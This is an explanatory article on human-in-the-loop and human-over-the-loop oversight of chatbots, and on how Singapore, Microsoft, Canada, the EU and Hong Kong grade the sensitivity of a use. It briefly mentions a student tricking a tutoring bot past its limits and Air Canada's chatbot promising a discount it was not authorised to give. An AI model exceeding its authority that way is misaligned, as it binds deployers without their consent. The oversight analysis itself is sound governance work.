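# Human-in-the-loop and human-over-the-loop oversight of chatbots, and how the sensitivity of a use decides between them

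## What do human-in-the-loop and human-over-the-loop mean for a chatbot?

A chatbot is a program that converses with people in ordinary language. Companies, hospitals and public bodies use chatbots to answer questions. Newer ones typically run on a large language model, which is software that learned from a large amount of text and writes its answers piece by piece. These models sometimes produce fluent but false statements, called hallucinations. Some chatbots can also pay refunds, change addresses or book appointments. The deployer, the organisation that offers the chatbot to users, therefore has to decide how its own staff will oversee the chatbot's dealings with the public.

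In a human-in-the-loop design, the AI only recommends or drafts, and nothing takes effect until a person approves it. In a human-over-the-loop design, which many writers call human-on-the-loop, the AI acts by itself while a person supervises and can take over. In a human-out-of-the-loop design, no one can override the AI as it runs. Many deployers choose among these designs by a sensitivity-of-use assessment, a review before deployment of how much harm a particular use could do. People use these terms for quite different arrangements, so a deployer that promises a "human over the loop" may be committing to rather little.

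### The path of one message

Suppose a customer of an online shop writes that her new kettle arrived broken and asks for her money back. The shop's software passes her message to a language model along with standing instructions and, in many systems, a few passages from the shop's returns policy. The model drafts a reply, which a person or another program may check. The software then shows the reply to the customer, and if the bot has access to the payment system, it may also issue the refund. The software logs the conversation.

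A person can stand at any of these points:

- Before the draft. A rule sends certain messages straight to staff, for instance any that mention an injury, and the bot never answers them.
- Between the draft and the reply. An employee reads the draft, then sends it, rewrites it or throws it away.
- Beside the conversation. Replies go out without approval while an employee watches and can break in. An alert, which is a signal from the bot or from a monitoring program that a person should look, may draw the employee's attention. A handoff then transfers the conversation from the bot to the employee.
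- Between the decision and the action. The bot writes to the customer freely, but the refund waits for an employee's approval.
- After the conversation. An employee reviews a sample of finished conversations. This audit after the fact comes too late for the customer with the kettle, though in time to correct the bot for others.

A second chatbot can check the draft instead of a person, as Meincke and Terwiesch (2025) describe in *Reimagining Customer Service Journeys with LLMs*, a white paper from the Wharton School. For example, a student may trick a tutoring bot into giving away the answer to a homework problem, but find it much harder to trick a second bot whose only instruction is to block full solutions. This can be a good safeguard, but no person is in or over the loop unless the second bot can alert one. The second bot also has to wait for the first to finish writing before it can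 judge the whole reply, as would a human reviewer at the same point.

### The Singapore definitions

The three definitions come, in nearly their present form, from the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), Singapore's privacy regulator. It released a voluntary guide for companies, PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2019), in January 2019 and a second edition, PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), a year later.

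In both editions, human-in-the-loop means that a human has full control and the AI only provides recommendations or input. A decision cannot go ahead without "affirmative actions by the human", such as a command to proceed. The example is a doctor who uses AI to find possible diagnoses for an unfamiliar condition and then makes the diagnosis herself. PDPC also requires the AI to give her enough information to make an informed decision, such as the factors behind a recommendation and their weights. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent would be to give the reviewer the whole conversation and the policy passage the draft relies on, since a reviewer who sees only the draft can judge little beyond whether it reads well.

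A chatbot is human-in-the-loop only if a person must act to approve each reply before it is sent. Suppose an operator sees each draft for ten seconds, after which the software sends it unless she presses stop. This design is human-over-the-loop even if she reads every reply, because silence is not an affirmative act. A quick test is that the operator is in the loop if customers have to wait while she is at lunch, and at most over it if replies keep going out. Singapore's more recent guidance on AI agents, which are systems that plan and act over several steps, contains a rule of this kind. The Infocomm Media Development Authority's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends denying an action by default when the human supervisors are unreachable.

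PDPC classes a system as human-out-of-the-loop if people have no option to override it. PDPC's examples are a program that recommends products to shoppers and an airline's scheduling software.

Only the definition of human-over-the-loop changed between the 2019 and 2020 editions. In 2019 PDPC wrote only that people could adjust parameters while the algorithm was running, and gave the example of a driver who changes the route on a satellite navigation system. The 2020 edition puts the person in a monitoring or supervisory role, able to take control when the model meets "unexpected or undesirable events", such as model failure. PDPC lists this change as a clarification, but it reads more like a new definition, since a person can adjust parameters without monitoring the system.

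The satellite navigation example is still in the second edition, but it fits chatbots badly. The driver is both the user and the supervisor, and she can see the road. A customer who asks a chatbot about a returns policy usually does not know the policy, so she is poorly placed to notice a wrong answer. For a chatbot, the person over the loop has to be someone on the deployer's side.

### Where the terms came from

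"The loop" has no very precise meaning. The legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, use it interchangeably with "algorithmic decisionmaking process", and DiNapoli (2026) cites that usage in *The End of the Loop*, an article on military AI. The phrase "human in the loop" is older than both papers and, according to Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021), began in engineering as a requirement for a person who could halt a system. If that history is right, PDPC's scheme would classify the original "human in the loop" as over the loop.

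Military planners popularized the term "on the loop". The US Air Force's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009), quoted in Computerwoche's *U.S. Air Force foretells drone that can make attack decisions*, forecast that people would increasingly be "on the loop" and monitor the execution of certain decisions. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons into the three classes that PDPC would later apply to business software: those that fire only on a human command, those whose human operator can override them, and those with no human involvement. The Pentagon called a weapon with a person on the loop a "human-supervised autonomous weapon system".

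The change was appealing partly because it let one person oversee more machines. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Keeping the Human Involved*, an Air Force colonel explains "on the loop" as putting a pilot who previously flew a single aircraft in charge of a fleet of small drones. Chatbot deployers have much the same reason to be interested, because an employee who approves every reply can serve only so many customers.

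The objection to the term came from the same debate. A briefing paper by Human Rights Watch (2013) treats some weapons as fully autonomous even though a person is technically on the loop, because the supervision is too limited to count. Carnegie Council goes further, accusing policymakers of co-opting the phrase to distance people from the systems. Most chatbot mistakes do little harm, but the point about limited supervision still applies. An employee with a takeover button and several hundred open conversations is formally over the loop, but may be unable to supervise them in practice.

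### Three arrangements with one name

In 2020, PDPC defined human-over-the-loop oversight as live monitoring with the power to take over. For a chatbot, this means that someone is on duty while conversations run, sees them or receives alerts about them, and can stop the bot mid-conversation.

Microsoft used "human-over-the-loop" differently in the second volume of PDPC's *Compendium of Use Cases*, a collection of company accounts published in October 2020. Its bot answers simple questions about insurance claims and refers complex requests to people, so no one needs to be watching. Relying on the bot to sort the requests is a real weakness, because the misreading that produces a wrong answer can also prevent the referral. If the bot classifies a complicated question as simple, the customer gets a confident reply and no employee learns of it.

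Two other companies in the compendium use the term in roughly Microsoft's way, though for software other than chatbots. Engineers at IBM Manufacturing Solutions first reviewed every prediction a model made about the risk of defects in product batches. Later they reviewed only the batches the model marked as high-risk, which the company described as a move from in the loop to over the loop. The insurer Sompo Holdings Asia sends suspicious accident claims to its investigators and pays low-risk claims immediately.

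Such systems are easier to understand one case at a time. At Sompo, a person decides every suspicious claim, which is human-in-the-loop. Going by the compendium's account, no person decides the other claims before payment, which comes close to human-out-of-the-loop. "Over the loop" describes this mixture, which works only as well as the claims are sorted. To deal with sorting errors, IBM preferred having engineers check sound batches that the model had wrongly flagged to letting defective ones reach the market. A deployer makes the same kind of choice when it sets how readily a chatbot refers customers to staff.

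The third usage requires the least human involvement. TAIGER, a Singapore company whose software extracts data from documents, applies the term human-over-the-loop to the stage at which its clients stop verifying every result and check the output on a schedule instead. This may be sensible for stored documents, because a client who finds a wrong entry can often correct it before anyone has relied on it. But by the time someone checks a chatbot's replies, the customer has already read them and may have acted on them. Nobody can take over a conversation that has ended, so under PDPC's own definition a scheduled check of a chatbot's replies is an audit after the fact.

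All three usages appear in documents that PDPC published, so a deployer could cite the regulator for any of them. They differ in whether a person can change a given reply before the customer relies on it. Someone monitoring the conversation live can do this if they notice the problem in time. With referral, a person can do it only in conversations the bot passes on, and with a scheduled check they can't do it at all.

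### Six workflows for a hospital

Meincke and Terwiesch make a finer division, into six workflows for customer service by chatbot. They illustrate each with a patient preparing for surgery at a hypothetical hospital. They report no trial that compares the six. The last column of the table applies the three definitions to their workflows.

| Workflow | Hospital example | What the person does | Design |
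|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Person answers, chatbot audits later | Staff tell a patient whether she may drink coffee on the morning of surgery; a language model later searches the chats for mistakes | Writes every reply | Human-in-the-loop, but trivially: the AI sends nothing |
| 2. Person answers, chatbot audits live | A model follows the conversation and alerts an operator who forgets to warn the patient that she cannot drive afterwards | Writes every reply, with corrections from the AI | Human-in-the-loop, again trivially |
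| 3. Chatbot recommends, person decides and responds | A model narrows thousands of care providers to a handful; the operator picks one and explains the choice | Chooses among options | Human-in-the-loop |
| 4. Chatbot prepares, person responds | A model drafts instructions on arrival time, medicines and recovery; the operator approves them, perhaps with small edits | Approves one prepared answer | Human-in-the-loop |
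| 5. Chatbot responds, person audits live | Patients write to a chatbot on the hospital's website; an operator approves each reply before it appears | Approves replies or handles exceptions | Straddles human-in-the-loop and human-over-the-loop |
| 6. Chatbot responds, person audits later | The chatbot answers patients directly; management reviews the chats from time to time | Reviews finished conversations | Human-out-of-the-loop, with audit after the fact |

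Workflow 5 is hard to classify because it covers two different designs. Meincke and Terwiesch write that the operator's oversight may consist of formally approving a response or of handling an exception where the chatbot cannot help. With approval, every reply waits for the operator, as in the hospital example, where the chatbot's answer needs approval before it appears in the chat. With exception handling, ordinary replies go out automatically and the operator deals with the rest. Meincke and Terwiesch would ideally have the chatbot call for help when it is uncertain, or have a second chatbot watch the conversation and alert the operator. Both methods suit a person over the loop, since an operator who must approve every reply needs alerts only to put urgent drafts first.

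The ambiguity matters in practice because they say workflow 5 could be much more efficient than workflow 4, since one operator can oversee several chatbots in parallel. That is easy to believe if the operator handles only exceptions. If she approves every reply, the gap is much smaller, because in workflow 4 she also reads and approves a finished draft. Workflow 5 would then save only the time she spends on small edits. A hospital that read the description quickly might budget for an operator who handles only exceptions but tell its patients that she approves every reply.

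The general phrase "human in the loop" is also used inconsistently. Meincke and Terwiesch introduce all six workflows as having a human in the loop, but then describe workflow 6 as handling requests "without a human in the loop". In the introduction, the phrase seems to mean that people are involved somewhere, while in workflow 6 it covers only people who act during the conversation. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop (2025)* finds that the term covers technically different set-ups, and that UK and EU legal frameworks focus on certain set-ups, which may not achieve what lawmakers want.

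They also allow for a hybrid, in which one organisation runs different workflows for different kinds of request. So the label may apply to a type of request rather than to the whole bot.

### Messages, actions and outcomes

Even for a single request, the label depends on whether the person oversees the chatbot's message, its action or the outcome. The message is the text that the user reads. An action is a change the bot makes in another system, such as a payment or a new address in a customer record. The outcome is how the case ends, such as a shop accepting a return or an insurer rejecting a claim. Staff may approve any one of these without reviewing the others.

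The shop with the broken kettle might let its bot explain the returns policy while a supervisor watches the conversations, but require an employee to approve each refund. The messages would then be human-over-the-loop and the refunds human-in-the-loop, though the customer would experience both as one conversation. Microsoft's insurance example similarly distinguishes a bot that answers questions about claims from one that processes them.

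Guidance on agents has moved towards attaching approval to actions. IMDA describes four levels of human involvement, from closest to loosest. At the first, a person reviews and approves every action the agent takes. At the second, the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as before a payment, and the person can intervene at any time. At the third, the agent needs approval only at critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount. At the fourth, the agent needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions afterwards. The two middle levels are human-in-the-loop for some actions and looser for the rest, so the three-way vocabulary has no single term for either.

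One of IMDA's case studies shows how fine the division can get. CodeBuddy, a programming assistant built by the Chinese company Tencent, reads files without approval, but by default it needs approval to edit them, and that approval lasts for only one session. In another case study, the recruitment company X0PA uses agents in hiring, including interview agents, but a person approves the outcomes (shortlisting and final selection).

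An older example separates the two approaches differently. Suade Labs, which sells software for regulatory reporting, told PDPC that it keeps a human in the loop for the software's recommendations because interpreting them takes expert knowledge and a mistake would be costly. It uses a human-over-the-loop approach for tuning the model, so that users can choose whether it errs towards false alarms or missed problems. This 2020 example still uses the term in its 2019 sense of adjusting parameters. The equivalent for a chatbot would be an employee who changes how cautiously the bot answers but never reads a conversation.

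IMDA's examples of irreversible actions that call for human approval include "sending communications", alongside deleting data and making payments. Read literally, that would cover every reply a chatbot sends. IMDA is unlikely to intend that, since it also writes that continuous oversight of all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale. But some messages can have the same consequences as an action. In a case that Meincke and Terwiesch cite, Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a discount after a death in the family, and the airline had to pay it. An approval step on payments alone would not have stopped that message, because the chatbot itself moved no money.

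Human approval of outcomes can also miss errors made earlier in the conversation. An employee who decides an insurance claim usually sees the case as the chatbot assembled it, through the questions it asked, the documents it requested and perhaps a summary it wrote. If the bot never asked whether the water came from a burst pipe or a flood, the employee may approve a rejection that depends on the missing answer. She has performed the affirmative act that PDPC's definition requires, but nobody supervised the bot while it assembled the file. Crootof and colleagues urge policymakers to regulate the whole "human-in-the-loop system" rather than just place a person in it. For a chatbot, that system includes the conversation before the decision.

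## How do organisations grade the sensitivity of a chatbot's use?

Most organisations start from how bad the harm would be and how likely it is, but their methods for turning this into a grade differ. Microsoft keeps a short list of serious harms, any one of which sends a project to review. Singapore's regulator uses a grid, Canada's government adds up points, and the European Union lists sensitive purposes in a law. Hong Kong's privacy regulator leaves most of the assessment to the organisation using the chatbot, then recommends an oversight design. The same chatbot can therefore be high-risk under one method and fairly ordinary under another.

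### Microsoft's sensitive-use review

In the 2020 account that PDPC published, Microsoft wrote that it assesses the sensitivity of every AI use case to determine how much human involvement it needs. It looked for harms such as the denial of important services to individuals, and thought chatbots generally unlikely to cause them. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) sets out three criteria, and a project needs to meet only one of them to count as sensitive:

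- A consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities. Microsoft's example is a system that prioritises access to healthcare.
- Significant physical or psychological injury, as with a system that gives safety alerts in a factory.
- A restriction of human rights, for instance by cameras in public spaces that could limit people's right to assemble.

Foreseeable misuse counts as well as intended use, which matters for chatbots because people can type anything into them. A shop's returns bot would normally meet none of the criteria. A bot that tells tenants whether they qualify for housing support could meet the first, even if an official makes the decision later.

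At Microsoft, an employee who thinks a project meets one of the criteria reports it through a central tool, according to the company's training module *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*. A "Responsible AI Champ", the local contact for the company's AI policies, then gathers the facts with the Office of Responsible AI and looks for earlier decisions on similar cases. If there are none, or if the case needs more expertise, it goes to a working group of specialists. It can then go to the company's AI ethics committee, and senior leadership decides novel cases with a high impact. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes a somewhat different set-up, with a standing team drawn from fields such as engineering, law and social science, and a panel of further experts on human rights, privacy and security.

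Reviewers can ask for technical changes, staff training or a narrower project, and at times they have advised teams not to go ahead. In one case, a law enforcement agency wanted to use face recognition to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, check prisoners in, and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around the prison. The reviewers refused to support its use at traffic stops because they thought the technology was too immature, given the harm a mistake could do. They allowed a proof of concept inside the prison, on condition that people kept appropriate control and staff received training. A chatbot that does several jobs may likewise need a separate decision for each one.

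Microsoft does not allow deployments in its "restricted" categories. In its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission, it also describes "unsupported" uses, which are foreseeable uses that the system's makers did not design or evaluate it for, or that they advise customers to avoid.

Microsoft says the review team has processed over 1,900 submissions since 2019, of which more than 450 arrived between July 2025 and June 2026. Over 30% of the recent cases involved AI agents, including agents that operate a computer, or other autonomy in office work. Nearly 30% were custom solutions for customers. Of those, almost 21% (very roughly 28 cases) concerned healthcare and life sciences, and 10% (very roughly 13) concerned financial services. Microsoft breaks the cases down by technology and by customer but not by outcome, so readers can't tell from the figures how often a review changed a design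 or stopped a project, which would be the best evidence that the grading has an effect.

A finding that a use is sensitive does not lead to any particular level of human involvement. Three of Microsoft's own products went through the review and came out with different arrangements:

- Smart Impression drafts the summary section of a radiology report. A radiologist has to sign off the draft before it can enter the patient's record, which is human-in-the-loop.
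- Copilot Cowork sends emails and manages calendars. Users must approve each action that sends or modifies content, unless they already gave permission in their instructions.
- Copilot Health is a chatbot for personal health questions. More than 250 clinicians, along with members of the public, took part in evaluating it, and it asks follow-up questions when a user leaves out something relevant. None of the measures that Microsoft describes has a clinician approve individual replies.

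The health chatbot is arguably the most dangerous of the three for a layperson to use unsupervised, yet humans are least involved in its individual outputs. There may be good reasons for this, such as the large number of questions. But an outsider who knew only that Microsoft had graded the product as sensitive would probably guess wrong about who checks its replies.

### Singapore's matrix

The 2020 edition of PDPC's framework sets out a more structured method. An organisation first states its commercial aims for the AI, such as lower costs, and weighs them against the risks. It then defines "harm" for its own setting, since a hospital worries about wrong diagnoses and a clothing store about wrong recommendations. Finally, it places the decision on a four-cell grid by rating the severity and the probability of harm each as high or low.

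PDPC adds in a footnote that other factors may be relevant, including whether the harm is physical or intangible, whether it can be reversed and, relatedly, whether the person affected can obtain recourse. Reversibility is useful to consider for a chatbot because some small errors are permanent. If a shop's bot gives a customer the wrong price, the shop can refund her, but a tenant who misses an appeal deadline because a bot gave her the wrong date may have no remedy.

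The footnote's remaining factor is whether it is feasible or meaningful to involve a human, which PDPC thinks it is not in high-speed financial trading. This factor fits oddly with the others because it measures how hard oversight is rather than how much harm the system could do. If a bot advises on doses of medicine, its mistakes are no less dangerous when nobody can feasibly check it, and the deployer might reasonably conclude that it should not use a bot there. PDPC does suggest considering alternatives without AI where the cost of using AI ethically outweighs the benefits. For safety-critical systems, it wants a person to be able to take control or, failing that, to shut the system down safely.

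In its framework, PDPC works through only one case from the grid to a design, in which an online retailer wants to recommend food products automatically. The severity of a wrong recommendation is low because customers still decide what to buy, so the assessment points to human-out-of-the-loop. PDPC notes that the probability could be high or low, so severity alone determines the design here. It assigns no design to the two high-severity cells. PDPC calls the example simple and suggests that organisations try the method on harder cases.

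PDPC's leaflet *Responsible AI Made Easy for Organisations* fills the gap with a single scale. It places human-out-of-the-loop at the low end of "severity and probability of harm", human-over-the-loop in the middle and human-in-the-loop at the high end. The scale is easier to use than the grid only because it treats severity and probability as one quantity. The chatbot failures that deployers should worry about most are severe and rare, such as one dangerous piece of medical advice among thousands of harmless replies. An organisation can't tell from the scale whether a chatbot that fails this way belongs in the middle or at the high end.

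The grid can also rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose an organisation counts a probability of 10% or more as high and a loss of $1,000 or more as severe. A bot with a 9% chance of costing each customer $900 then falls in the mildest cell, with an expected loss of $81 per customer. A bot with an 11% chance of costing each customer $50 falls in a worse cell because its probability is high, although its expected loss is only $5.50 per customer. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox made this objection to such grids in general. Adding cells would shrink these errors but not remove them.

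PDPC's grid also works poorly for chatbots with many users. It defines both axes by the harm that results from a decision about one individual or organisation, so the number of users makes no difference to the grade. A bot that gives harmful advice in one conversation out of 5,000 is very unlikely to harm any one user, but at 100,000 conversations a month it still harms 20 people. PDPC recognises that some risks appear only at group level, but it offers no way to place them on the grid.

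### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's federal government grades sensitivity with numbers. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it uses an automated system for administrative decisions, official decisions that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests.

Having an official make the final decision does not exempt a department from the assessment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explicitly includes systems that only assist an officer and those with a human in the loop. A bot that gives office opening hours is probably exempt because it doesn't support a decision about anyone.

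The questionnaire, as the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* described it in October 2025, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. The total is the raw impact score. Another 41 questions, worth up to 75 points, concern mitigation: whom the department consulted, how it checks the quality of its data, what recourse people have and how it protects their privacy. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points deducts 15% from its raw score. The result as a percentage of the maximum gives the level:

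| Level | Score | Typical effects of the decision | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | The system may decide without direct human involvement |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | Likely reversible and short-term | The same as Level I |
| III, high | 51–75% | Hard to reverse and ongoing | People intervene at specific points and make the final decision |
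| IV, very high | 76–100% | Irreversible and perpetual | The same as Level III |

The last column follows the directive's wording in 2024. Under that wording, a Level III system also needed approval from the department's deputy head, its most senior official, and a Level IV system needed approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat still lists the extent of human involvement among the requirements that increase with the level.

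### A benefits chatbot, scored

Suppose a department wants a chatbot to handle applications for a winter heating benefit. The bot interviews applicants, reads the documents they upload and recommends approval or refusal. The scores in this table are invented, but the areas and maximum scores are real.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum | The heating bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
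| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 10 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 28 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 31 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 92 |

The raw score of 92 is 54% of the maximum, which puts the bot at Level III. An official has to make the final decision on every application.

Suppose the department has prepared well and earns 60 of the 75 mitigation points, or 80%. It then deducts 15% of 92, or 13.8 points. The remaining 78.2 points are 46% of the maximum, so the bot is at Level II and may refuse applicants without an official's involvement. (This assumes that the level depends on the score after the deduction. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat refers only to the project's "score percentage", but the deduction would have little purpose otherwise.) Any system with a raw score between 51% and just under 59% can drop to Level II in the same way. Consultation, audit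 trails and privacy safeguards are useful, but they don't replace an official who notices that the bot has misread a gas bill. A good appeals process comes closer, although it helps only applicants who appeal.

The rule for missing information is harder to defend. A team that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for the mitigation questions, since the team gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but for the risk questions it can understate the risk. If the heating bot runs on another company's model, and the department can't answer risk questions that would have added eight points, the raw score falls from 92 to 84. That is 49.7%, or Level II, before any deduction for mitigation, so the department would need less human involvement because it knew less about its own system. Giving unknown answers to risk questions the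 highest score would be safer and would give departments a reason to find out.

Adding up points also allows a low score in one area to offset a high score in another, and the questions about data are worth slightly more in total than those about impact. A different bot, which collects almost no data but makes decisions that can ruin people, might score 48 out of 52 for impact and only 34 points in the other five areas together. Its total of 82 is 49% of the maximum, which puts it at Level II. Microsoft's criteria would prevent this, because a single serious harm is enough to trigger a review. However, Microsoft's trigger has the same result for a mildly sensitive bot and an extremely sensitive one, while a points system can separate them. Adding a rule that a very high impact score means at least Level III would be an easy way to combine the methods.

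Even when an organisation grades a use correctly, the oversight required at that level can miss some of the people affected. At Level III, an official makes the final decision on each application received. But if the chatbot wrongly tells an applicant that she would not qualify and she gives up, no official ever reviews her case.

### The EU's list and Hong Kong's framework

The European Union's AI Act (2024) grades a system mainly by its purpose. It bans a few practices and lists many more purposes as high-risk, in areas such as education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services. One entry covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits. The heating bot would therefore start out as high-risk in Europe, even if its developers had documented their safeguards well.

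A system whose purpose is on the list can still be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. The company that provides the system makes this judgement first and has to document it. Systems that profile people cannot be exempt. The heating bot might qualify if it only collected documents, but would be much less likely to if it recommended refusals.

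A list is quick to apply but can treat similar uses differently. The insurance entry covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. It does not cover a bot that decides claims on household policies, although Microsoft suggested in its 2020 example that a person might need to decide insurance claims. Most customer-service bots are not high-risk under the act, and their main duty is to tell people that they are talking to a machine. Providers of high-risk systems must make human oversight possible, but the act does not in general require deployers to choose human-in-the-loop over human-over-the-loop.

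Hong Kong's Office of the Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data addresses this choice more directly in *Artificial Intelligence: Model Personal Data Protection Framework* (2024), a voluntary framework for organisations that buy AI systems and use them with personal data. Under the framework, organisations weigh the sensitivity, volume and quality of the data together with the likelihood and severity of harm to individuals. The regulator recommends human-in-the-loop for high-risk systems and accepts human-out-of-the-loop for those with minimal risk. The middle option, "human-in-command", is close to human-over-the-loop because people supervise the system and intervene when necessary. An organisation may also consider it where human-in-the-loop would be impractical or not cost-effective. As with PDPC's feasibility factor, the cost of oversight can therefore influence a choice that is supposed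 to depend on risk.

| Method | What it grades | Who grades | Output | Does a level of human involvement follow automatically? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's sensitive-use review | A project's foreseeable use and misuse, against three harms | An employee reports it; internal specialists review it | Sensitive or not, then requirements for that case | No, reviewers decide case by case |
| PDPC's matrix (Singapore) | The harm from a decision about an individual or organisation | The deployer | One of four cells | Only in the low-severity example; the leaflet's scale suggests a design for each grade |
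| Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Canada) | A system that makes or supports official decisions | The department, with outside peer review from Level II | A percentage and one of four levels | Yes, for the decision, though not for the bot's messages |
| AI Act (EU) | The purpose of a system | The provider first, subject to enforcement by authorities | Banned, high-risk, or subject to lighter duties or none | In part: high-risk systems must allow oversight, but the design is open |
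| Model framework (Hong Kong) | The risk to individuals from a system that uses personal data | The deployer | A position between low and high risk | As a recommendation, with room for practicality |

### How reliable are the grades?

Under all five methods, the organisation that wants to use or sell the system makes the first assessment. It has an interest in a low grade, because a high one requires more time and staff. But even an honest organisation will tend to miss uses it has graded too low. Mastercard's procedure, which PDPC presents as a good example, shows why. The company scores each proposed AI project for risk and refers the high-risk ones to a council of senior staff, while low-risk projects go straight to development. The council can correct a team that overstates its project's risk, but it never sees a high-risk project that the team has scored as low-risk. Microsoft has the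 same difficulty to the extent that it relies on employees to recognise and report sensitive uses.

Nobody could review every case in depth. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft received nearly 2,500 generative AI cases for expert guidance, in addition to the sensitive uses. It has tried to make the first step less subjective by having employees answer a few factual questions. Software then directs them to the relevant requirements, with quality checks on the process. This seems like the right approach to projects that differ only in detail, and to chatbots in particular, because a team will find it harder to slant its answer to "does the bot see medical records?" than to "is the risk significant?".

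Canada has stronger external checks. Departments must publish their results, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires outside experts to review projects at Levels II to IV. But the department's own score determines whether a project gets a peer review, so a system wrongly placed at Level I avoids the review that might have caught the mistake. The Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a consultation document that does not represent the government's official view, lists both peer review and periodic review under "Challenges & Risks". Its *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that departments also formally approve the results before publishing them, which would make a named person within the department responsible for the grade.

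There is little evidence on whether different graders would agree. The closest thing to a test is *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), in which appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI in business, tried to classify 106 business systems under the draft of the EU's law. It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk but could not settle the other 40%, so the true share of high-risk systems in the sample could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The study measured how unclear the draft rules were, not how often two graders disagreed. Still, if specialists can't classify two systems in five, ordinary project teams will presumably reach different answers. A better test would give several teams the same chatbot descriptions, compare their grades, and later check these against the complaints and losses that the chatbots caused.

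Organisations also disagree in the published cases. Microsoft thought that a bot that processes insurance claims might need a human in the loop, while Sompo, working with the national programme AI Singapore, chose human-over-the-loop for accident claims. The two approaches may differ less in practice than in name, since both companies would have a person decide the cases that could go badly for the customer.

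Defenders of these methods can say that a grade is not meant to be precise. Microsoft describes its trigger as a simple way to find cases that need extra scrutiny, and as a starting point that other organisations should adapt. PDPC values the written record, which helps an organisation answer later challenges from individuals and regulators. This defence is fair when a rough grade leads to a closer look. It works less well for Canada's levels, where a difference of one or two percentage points can decide whether an official has to approve a refusal.

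A grade that was right at launch can also become wrong later. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has departments complete the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before launch. They must then update it on a schedule and whenever the system's functionality or scope changes, so a heating bot that gains the power to issue payments should be reassessed. The Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems with many users or a high impact level.

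It is less likely to catch a change that comes from the users. If people start asking the heating bot whether moving in with a partner would affect their disability payments, the bot may answer, and its use becomes more sensitive even though no one has changed the software. Microsoft noticed something similar in its general assistant, Copilot, where nearly one in five health-related conversations involved people assessing their own symptoms. The deployer can see such a shift only if someone reads or counts the conversations. A sensible rule would be to repeat the assessment when more than a set share of conversations concern a subject that the original grade did not cover, and to do so at once if a single wrong answer on that subject could harm someone's health or make them lose their income.

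## Which design does a given grade call for?

A high grade generally calls for human-in-the-loop oversight and a moderate one for human-over-the-loop. The deployer should make this choice separately for each of the chatbot's tasks, because most chatbots do many harmless things and a few risky ones. The deployer also has to consider whether an employee would make fewer mistakes than the bot, what the employee's time costs, and whether staff could review the cases quickly enough.

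### One insurance bot, several designs

In its 2020 insurance example, Microsoft suggested human-over-the-loop for a bot that answers simple questions and human-in-the-loop for one that processes claims. According to PDPC's compendium, this was because a claim could be complex and a rejection could harm the claimant. The claims bot could still make recommendations, but "a human should make any decision".

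In practice, an insurer would probably offer its customers a single bot that does both jobs. It would then have to choose a design for each task, perhaps as follows:

| Task | What a mistake does | Design |
|---|---|---|
| Giving opening hours | The customer makes a wasted trip | Human-out-of-the-loop, with audit after the fact |
| Reporting the status of a claim | The customer plans around a wrong date, or sees someone else's claim | Human-over-the-loop |
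| Taking the details of a claim | A missing or wrong answer distorts the later decision | Human-over-the-loop, with a check of the file before any decision |
| Recommending payment | The insurer pays too much, or pays a fraudster | Human-in-the-loop above a set amount; below it, the bot may pay by itself |
| Rejecting a claim | The claimant goes without money that the insurer owes her | Human-in-the-loop, whatever the amount |

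The bot can read opening hours from a database, so a supervisor would add almost nothing. Claim status is nearly as simple, but it involves personal data. The best protection is software that limits the bot to the logged-in customer's records. A supervisor is useful mainly when a customer disputes the bot's answer.

Taking details is harder to oversee. An employee who approved every question would slow the interview down and could still overlook a question the bot never asked. It would be better to show the claimant a summary she can correct, and to give the employee who decides the claim both the summary and the full conversation. The bot may also collect too much. Google, IMDA and two other Singapore agencies tested an AI agent that helped people apply for social assistance, and in a significant number of cases the agent included personal details that did not belong in the application.

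Microsoft's reasoning supports human approval of rejections better than human approval of payments. An insurer can afford to pay a small claim by mistake, but a customer whose claim is wrongly rejected may not be able to afford the loss. This supports Sompo's practice of paying low-risk claims immediately. An insurer could let its bot approve small claims but leave every rejection to a human. The main drawback is that fraudsters will learn the limit and file claims just below it.

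Some questions that look simple should be treated like claim rejections, because a customer who wrongly hears that her policy does not cover a burst pipe may never file a claim. The insurer could let the bot explain what the policy covers but require a handoff to a person before it tells anyone that they have no claim.

### When is a person worth the cost?

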